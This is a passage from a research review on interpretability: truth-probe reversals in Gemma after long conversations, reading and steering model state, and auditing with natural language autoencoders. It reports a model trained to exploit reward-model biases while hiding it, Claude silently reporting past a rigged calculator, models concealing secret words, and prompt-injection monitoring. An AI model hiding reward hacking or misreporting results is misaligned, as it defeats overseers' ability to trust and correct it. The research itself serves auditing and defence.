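| Would a surgeon looking for a chakra find nothing? | Yes (factual) | 2 | −1.5 |
| | No | −1 | −0.5 |

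Before the conversation, the margin is $(3+2) + (2+1) = 8$. Afterwards it is $(-2-1) + (-1.5+0.5) = -4$, so the readings have reversed.

The factual answer is "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other, and the real question sets are balanced in the same way. A direction that represented only the word "Yes" would add as much to one question as it subtracted from the other, so the margin would be zero.

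The margin also stays the same when every answer's score shifts by the same amount. If every score in the "before" column fell by 2.5, the margin would still be 8. But the factual answer to the second question would score −0.5, and a detector that labels every score below zero as false would mislabel it.

### Opposite day

In the first test, the user told the model that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The script then had the assistant give two wrong replies, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. Lampinen and colleagues had fit the regression only on questions without earlier context. Its separation of true and false answers shrank after the instruction and reversed after the wrong replies. A direction for ethical answers, found in the same way, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed a similar but noisier pattern.

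The model's answers reversed as well, so the direction may have represented which answer the model was supposed to give. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary use that answer is nearly always the true one, and a probe trained only on ordinary questions can't separate the expected answer from the true one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the regression with opposite-day versions of the questions added. It had to find a direction along which true answers scored higher whether or not the model was inverting its replies. They used this direction in the conversations that followed.

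### Consciousness and chakras

One conversation, from an earlier paper, was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly.

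| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the researchers counted an answer as factual if the model denied having subjective experiences. Some philosophers would dispute that label, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

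A single slow variable for "honest" or "inverted" answering could explain opposite day, when everything reversed, but not the two conversations, where it would have reversed the facts about sound and space as well. The model must have combined the conversation's content with each question's topic. It may have done this only when the question arrived. The researchers took no readings during the conversation, so they can't tell whether it happened earlier.

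The generic facts stay stable partly because of how Lampinen and colleagues chose a layer. They checked how well the regression classified generic questions in several contexts, including the conversations they were about to study, which favours layers where generic facts stay separable. However, the ordering of the conditions was the same in every layer where they could decode factuality reliably. They also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels. The directions it found often did worse than chance on generic questions after a conversation.

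The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and barely appeared in the 4-billion-parameter version. The smallest model may make less use of a long context.

### Scripts the model didn't write

The researchers placed both scripted conversations in Gemma's context as though they had taken place, but Gemma had written neither. They then held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it, and the margin reversed in much the same way.

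The text therefore produces the reversal whether or not the model wrote it. We should expect this, because a transformer's activations depend only on the text in its context. The live conversation could add only a test of whether Gemma's own wording has the same effect as someone else's. It does, so researchers can study these changes with scripts they fully control, like the paired nurse and florist transcripts.

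Another script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. An assessment that built up slowly would have changed less from one message to the next.

A single exchange could also undo much of the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message in which the user said the model was under evaluation and asked it to review its answers. In the scripted reply, the assistant criticised them. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but didn't become positive. The margin for generic facts fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

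Scripts in which the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings for questions about it. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed them more, but far less than the conversations did. This suggests that it matters whether the assistant asserts the claims itself or puts them in a story. But the stories also differed from the conversations in content and style, so a cleaner test would present the same claims in both forms.

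### The same push with opposite effects

The margin is computed from activations at an answer already in the text, so it can't show whether the direction influences which answer the model gives. To test for a causal effect, Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer to a generic question is "Yes". Steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier context, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation.

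A short calculation shows how this can happen. Adding a vector $w$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the log odds of "Yes" by approximately

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, g_c^\top w$$

where $g_c$ describes how sensitive the answer is to each part of the activation in context $c$. Suppose $g_c^\top w$ is 0.5 without context and −0.3 after the conversation. Steering with a strength of 4 then raises the log odds by 2 in the first case and lowers them by 1.2 in the second. The vector hasn't changed, but the later layers respond to it differently. The Jacobian lens, which averages such sensitivities over many prompts, would miss a reversal specific to one conversation.

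Length alone doesn't seem to cause such reversals. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt by adding vectors at about 36 paragraph breaks in a single answer. This removed 99 to 100% of the detected doubt at every stage, up to the 50th paragraph. The steering may have kept its effect because nothing in that answer gave the model a new role or contradicted what it had learned.

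### What the reversal could mean

Perhaps the model's assessment of the facts really changed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in a model's stated beliefs or behaviour after context accumulates, and Gemma's answers about chakras meet that definition. Context should also change some assessments. If a picture is described as "Four children are playing in some water", a model should rate "The children are wet" as more likely to be true.

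*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of sentences like these in four models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. The probes' readings for the second sentence usually depended on the first, but they often shifted after irrelevant sentences too. Moving the representation of the first sentence along the truth direction tended to move the reading for the second as well. A judgement stored at one sentence can therefore affect the judgement of a later one, and each claim the assistant makes about chakras might have this effect. But if the model had come to accept those claims, one critical exchange shouldn't have undone so much of the change.

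Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model's role changed. This fits the alternating readings in the argument and the weak effect of stories. Yet playing a role doesn't always move a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. When given a system prompt, the model adopted the character's identity every time. But claims the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, still scored close to other false claims on the same topics.

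Training the model on in-character replies raised the scores of such claims by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. By contrast, emergent misalignment raised the scores of statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues usually placed the statement in the user's message, but moving it to the assistant's reply didn't significantly change the results. A more important difference may be that their prompts established a character, whereas in the chakras conversation the assistant had already made many claims about the subject of the questions.

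The probe may also never have measured truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on models that played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes seemed to work when true answers came from the default assistant and false ones from the character. When both answers instead followed the same character prompt, one probe, which reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", fell from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.33 in Llama 3.3 70B. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the existing probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, so they seem to respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions.

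A probe can also follow whichever answer the model sticks to. Tran (*Not One Belief*, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's first answers to trivia questions and applied it unchanged after the user's next message. When the user simply asked again and the model repeated its mistake, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on held-out questions. After users suggested wrong answers, the probe's AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The rise on repeated mistakes was weaker in Llama 3 8B and did not appear reliably in four other models.

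Truth and consistency may be hard to separate because of how a truth direction forms during training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed in a one-layer transformer that such a direction can form because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so distinguishing them from false ones helps the model predict what comes next. In text like this, a true statement usually also fits the surrounding claims, but after a long conversation about the power of chakras, the statement that fits best is false.

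A probe's answers can be reversed even without a conversation if the probe is trained on a poorly chosen layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these probes classified nearly all such sentences correctly but got nearly all the versions with "not" wrong. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Layer choice probably doesn't explain Gemma's reversal, which continued through the later layers.

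The evidence best fits the explanation that the probe's output changed because the model took on a role, not because it changed what it represents as true. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. When the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 at separating them in Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.90 in two Gemma models, including Gemma 3 27B. A model can therefore still represent an answer as false while playing a character who believes it.

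But Lampinen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their opposite-day examples, and their direction still reversed. Either a long conversation changes more than a one-line character prompt does, or the difference comes from details such as which token each probe reads. Both teams studied Gemma 3 27B, so running the new probe on the chakras conversation would help show which.

### Rotation and reorganisation

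A negative margin doesn't mean that the model separates true and false answers less clearly. The regression is linear, so for each question the margin is

$$w^\top(h^{+} - h^{-}) = \|w\|\,\|h^{+} - h^{-}\|\cos\theta$$

where $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the activations at the factual and non-factual answers, and $\theta$ is the angle between their difference and the probe's direction $w$. Suppose $w$ has length 1. If the difference has length 1 and lies at 30 degrees to $w$, the margin is 0.87. If the difference doubles in length but rotates to 100 degrees, the margin is −0.35, even though the two answers are now further apart.

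In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found that adding a relevant passage rotated the direction separating true from false completions in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The directions with and without the passage were nearly orthogonal in early layers and much closer in the middle layers, though never identical. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it. Adding context also generally increased the separation between true and false completions.

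*Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* reports that context moves some concepts more than others, in a pattern shared across six model families. The pattern from one model helped predict the movements in another, so researchers might eventually be able to correct a probe for the context it is used in.

Context can also rearrange a model's representations of many concepts at once. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed this by giving Llama 3.1 8B sequences of everyday words generated by random walks, as Lepori and colleagues later did. When they arranged the words in a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the representations of those two words were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other in layer 26. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry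 of Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect in the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, where the path of the activations from token to token became straighter as the context grew.

A model can keep an old arrangement of concepts in its activations while also representing a new one. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components of the activations kept the normal calendar order. The scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth components, and with enough context the model followed it when predicting the next day. A probe trained on the normal order could therefore give a steady reading while the model was using the scrambled order.

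## What persistent state would change for auditing and steering

Even a probe that keeps its meaning throughout a conversation gives a reading only at the tokens where someone applies it. Auditors have to choose those tokens, because some methods take too much compute to run on a whole transcript and averaging can hide a brief signal. Developers who want to change a model's behaviour have to choose which tokens to edit. The right choices depend on whether the model carries an assessment continuously, retrieves it when needed or infers it again.

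### Where to read and where to edit

Suppose a pharmacy wants its chatbot to give every user the same advice about doses, so its developers try to find and remove the model's internal representation of the user as a nurse.

| Hypothesis | Where to read the profession | An edit that should last | An edit that shouldn't last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous presence | At a few tokens anywhere after she mentions it | Removing it at every token from then on | Removing it at one token of the cake recipe |
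| Retrieval on demand | At the storing positions, or just before the dosage answer | Changing every stored copy before she asks | Removing it just before one answer |
| Recomputation | Just before the dosage answer | Changing or deleting the clues | Removing it just before one answer |

On all three accounts, removing the profession just before the model answers the dosage question should change the answer. But the edit can't alter earlier positions, so the stored copies and the original clues remain. If she then asks about a second painkiller, the model can use them to treat her as a nurse again.

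Changing a stored copy works only if developers do it early enough. If they edit the user's first message before the model processes the rest of the conversation, everything the model computes later will reflect the edit. If they edit the cache afterwards, any conclusions the model has already stored at later tokens will remain. Li found that such conclusions, rather than the original field, drove most of a model's decision.

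The hypotheses also affect what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. If a good probe doesn't detect the user's profession at 20 random tokens, that is strong evidence that the model doesn't represent it continuously, but the model could still retrieve or infer it when needed. The auditor could prompt the model to do so by adding a question about the user's job. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets the model draw new inferences from the whole context, so the answer may reveal a judgement the model hadn't made while writing its replies.

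### How many readings a transcript is worth

Readings at neighbouring tokens often repeat the same information. Suppose a probe's reading has variance $\sigma^2$, and readings $k$ tokens apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$. The variance of an average over $n$ tokens includes the covariance of every pair of readings, which multiplies the usual $\sigma^2/n$ by about $1 + 2(\rho + \rho^2 + \dots)$. This series adds up to $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, so $n$ tokens are worth about

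$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent readings, as long as $n$ is large compared with the signal's timescale. The table applies this to 1,000 tokens and gives the standard error of the average for a reading with a standard deviation of 1.

| Lag-one correlation ρ | Independent readings in 1,000 tokens | Standard error of the average | Independent readings in ten tokens spaced 100 apart |
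|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.45 | 5 |

For the slowest signal, reading ten well-spaced tokens gives about as good an estimate as reading all 1,000. An auditor can therefore save compute by sampling sparsely, but can't improve the estimate much by reading more tokens from the same transcript. Treating the 1,000 readings as independent would make the reported standard error 14 times too small.

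How much an auditor gains by averaging a probe's readings across tokens depends on what varies slowly. If the model represents a nurse's profession at a constant strength and the probe's errors are independent at each token, averaging removes the errors quickly. But if she spends 100 tokens describing her ward, hospital vocabulary may raise the reading throughout, and averaging within that passage won't remove the effect. The auditor would learn more from other conversations.

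Averages are poorly suited to detecting a signal that appears at only a few tokens. The chance of finding such a signal increases with the number of tokens the auditor reads. If 2% of a reply's tokens carry evidence that the model thinks it is being tested, reading 200 random tokens instead of 10 can raise the measured rate of awareness from 18% to 98%, even though the model hasn't changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using their measure only for comparisons.

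### Choosing tokens and window sizes

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Claude generate about 500 tokens to explain each activation. Explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is therefore impractical, so an auditor has to choose which ones to explain.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) explained every token in a set of short transcripts from four open models, producing 4.7 million explanations. A judge model marked an explanation as relevant if it described the threat an auditor would be looking for. The transcripts came from four datasets: two contained attempts to hijack the model, one contained lies, and one came from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. In the dataset where the prompt told the model to guard an access code, 68 to 86% of explanations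 were relevant. In the other three, about 1 to 30% were.

A simple ranker that used only a token's position and its place in the chat format was good at finding relevant tokens. An audit of a transcript counted as successful if it found at least one relevant explanation. For instructions planted in a document, explaining the ranker's top 5% of tokens achieved 99.5% of the success rate of explaining every token, compared with 76.1% for a random 5%. For secret words, the figures were 95.8% and 59.4%. For lies, where the evidence was spread over the conversation, the ranker's figure was 81.3%. The ranker learned from labelled examples of the same threat, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for couldn't train one.

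The secret-word models are a useful test because they conceal the word for the whole transcript, but the word appeared in explanations at only 14 to 27% of tokens. In a part of the prompt that was identical across models with different secret words, the model's own word appeared in explanations at 12 to 25% of tokens and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the information must have come from the activations. A fact that holds for a whole conversation can apparently be readable at only a minority of tokens, although an NLA may also leave it out of a short explanation.

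Auditors can generate fewer explanations by averaging the activations over a window and explaining the average. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3 8B. In a test with a secret word, the word appeared in explanations mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows made it harder to recover. They also gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. In these cases, explanations were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token of the invented passage, and a wider window helped until it extended beyond that passage.

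If unrelated variation is independent at each token, averaging over 64 tokens reduces it by a factor of eight. A signal present at all 64 tokens keeps its strength and so stands out eight times more clearly, while a signal at only one token shrinks by a factor of 64 and stands out one-eighth as clearly. The best averaging window is therefore about as long as the signal lasts, but the auditor may not know that length in advance.

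Random sampling worked well for some lasting attributes of a text's author. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3 8B guess a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed better from NLA explanations of four to eight random tokens than from the text itself, so a few tokens can be enough to recover such attributes. But these attributes affect wording throughout a text, and Claude Opus 4.8 inferred them much better than Qwen from the text alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the model carried the attribute between the sampled tokens.

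Other assessments are very local. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception and incorrectness at the token where Opus gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. An auditor who skipped that token would have missed the assessment, and one who averaged over the reply might have too.

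### Detecting a prompt injection after it has passed

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor would benefit from a signal that lasts. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether features with slow learned decay rates provide one.

The transcripts came from Llama 3.3 70B acting as an agent in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Some contained an injection and others only harmless content. The researchers kept only failed attacks, because a successful one usually ends in an obvious malicious action that a monitor could detect without detecting the injection itself. A separate model, Gemma 2 2B, then read each transcript as a monitor.

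The researchers trained linear probes on the monitor's features at the last token of the untrusted text, then tested them up to 350 tokens later without retraining. Fast features and ordinary SAE features gave the strongest signal at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance farther from it. The slow features retained a clearer signal at those distances.

If the features are only as slow as the paper's examples, most of this retention can't come from the autoencoder's memory of the injection. With a decay rate of 0.92, the highest among those examples for Gemma, less than 2% of a contribution remains after 50 tokens. In that case, the slow features must have become active again later in the transcript. Gemma's activations may have carried information about the injection forward, or the later text may have revealed it. For example, the agent might have remarked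 on a strange instruction before ignoring it. The comparison had no surface-text baseline to separate these explanations.

The decline in the other probes is also ambiguous, because a fixed probe can fail when a direction changes its meaning, even if the information remains. Training a new probe at each distance would test whether the information is still there.

The researchers next checked whether these directions affect the monitor's verdict. They cut each transcript off at various distances after the untrusted text and asked the monitor whether to flag it. At the last token of the question, they added or subtracted a vector $v$ built from the probe's most important features, scaled to 10% of the activation's size. They measured

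$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\langle s(x + \alpha v) - s(x - \alpha v)\big\rangle$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $s$ is how strongly the monitor favours "yes" over "no". The direction from the slow features had the largest effect and consistently pushed the verdict the expected way. Directions from ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects.

This shows that the slow features can influence the monitor's judgement when it is about to answer. It doesn't show that the monitor held that judgement at the tokens in between, since on every account the relevant information will be present at the end of the question. It also doesn't show any effect on the original agent, because the researchers changed only Gemma's verdict on a finished transcript. They leave the question of whether such edits change what an agent does to future work.

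### Auditing with written explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help in a complete audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training documents described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

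AI agents investigated this model and won if they discovered that it encoded the fact that it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the model's training data won 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. Such descriptions appeared most often at the token that introduces the assistant's reply.

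NLAs can help, but most of these audits still failed. NLAs didn't help the agents find many more of the model's quirks. They raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data, but didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, where a query such as "reward model" led almost directly to the Oxford study. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it may have contributed its own knowledge of the study. Anthropic calls the setup a toy model of misalignment. The motivation was a permanent result of training, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well NLAs detect an assessment that a model forms during a conversation.

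NLA explanations contain false statements at a substantial rate, and more training barely changed it. One explanation of a rhyming couplet about a rabbit mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Specific claims that were wrong were usually still related to the subject.

Repetition also helps to identify true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true when they recurred in the explanations of the other nine. However, they could check only claims about the text, and the pattern may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

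This check favours slowly varying content. An assessment that the model represents at only one token, such as the discrepancy between 491 and 492, would fail the check even if the NLA described it correctly. The repetitions also aren't independent confirmations. If a signal has a lag-one correlation of 0.99, ten adjacent readings provide barely more information than one, so an NLA that misdescribes one activation could easily misdescribe its neighbours in the same way.

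Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded accurate statements and penalised inaccurate ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague instead of more informative. The judge could check statements only against the text and its likely continuations, so this training does not directly reward correct descriptions of the model's unspoken assessments.

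An explanation can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system of this kind whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though it accepts that the steering and realism experiments show some internal state tracking the difference between tests and ordinary use. For a known question, such as whether the user is a nurse, a probe therefore takes less compute and is probably more accurate. NLAs are most useful when auditors don't yet know what to ask.

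### Steering at one token

An edit at one token can have lasting effects because it changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, adding the right vector to one existing token can match the effect of adding text to the prompt.

The match holds exactly for one activation $h$ at the token that is attending. For a different activation $h'$, it still holds if the change in the query doesn't alter the attention weights. This is the case when

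$$\big(W_Q(h' - h)\big)^\top (k_i - k_j) = 0$$

for every pair of relevant keys $k_i$ and $k_j$, where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the query. All the attention scores then change by the same amount, which leaves their relative weights the same. Steering more tokens can add further conditions of this kind, so it doesn't necessarily make the effect more robust.

Steering was less reliable in a real model. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation of the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation to refer to a mouse and steered at the line break alone, using the same method as in their experiment with the reward for even numbers. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But steering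 succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

Editing the activation at a single token can fail completely when other positions hold the same information. Cheng and Zhang found this when they replaced the activation at the last example token in a prompt and the model continued with the original task. One-token steering is therefore most promising when the auditor has found the position that stores the information or wants to change only the next answer.

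### Steering at every token or within a limited range

Steering at every token doesn't require knowing where the model stores an assessment. Lu and colleagues steered models this way along the Assistant Axis. Small changes made the models more willing to adopt other identities, and larger changes often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style. The vector affects every token equally, including those where the model was already behaving as intended.

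The steering strength a model tolerates depends on which tokens receive the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used factors of up to 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama when steering either the last prompt token or all of the output. The maximum was 5 when steering all prompt tokens and 3 when steering both the prompt and the output. A strength chosen for the last prompt token could therefore be far too high for the whole conversation, though these limits don't show which method changes behaviour most effectively.

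Steering only some tokens is a compromise. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tests a version that decides at random whether to steer each one:

$$s_t = m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here $v$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes $p$ as a way to trade the strength of the effect against fluency. Random selection makes sense if the state is present throughout the context, since every token is then a reasonable target. If the model uses the state only at the token just before an answer, setting $p$ to 0.1 would leave that token unsteered nine times out of ten, although edits at other tokens could still affect the answer through attention.

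Two papers give some reason to expect that better token selection would help. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that an instruction in the prompt acts like steering with a different strength at each token, so a vector applied at uniform strength imitates it poorly. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) addresses how to choose tokens within a fixed budget and points out that random selection ignores the model's current state.

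Some steering methods, such as activation capping, intervene at a token only when its reading falls outside a set range. If 100 of 1,000 readings were too low, capping would change only those 100. Adding the same steering at every token, strongly enough to correct the low readings, would also push the other 900 away from their normal values.

Capping suits a state that appears intermittently, because it acts whenever the reading falls too low, and nobody has to predict where that will happen. Lu and colleagues used it to reduce harmful answers without lowering performance on their capability tests. Their result is the best practical evidence for any of these methods, though it doesn't show at which tokens the cap mattered. If the model comes to express the same assessment along another direction, the reading may stay in the normal range and the cap will do nothing.

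Researchers could compare these methods by having the nurse ask about two painkillers in separate messages. In one run they would remove her profession just before the first answer, in another at every token, and in a third only where the reading exceeds a limit. They would insert the same neutral first reply in every run, so its wording couldn't influence the second answer. If the one-token edit changed the first answer but the model treated her as a nurse again in the second, it must have recovered her profession from something the edit left intact.
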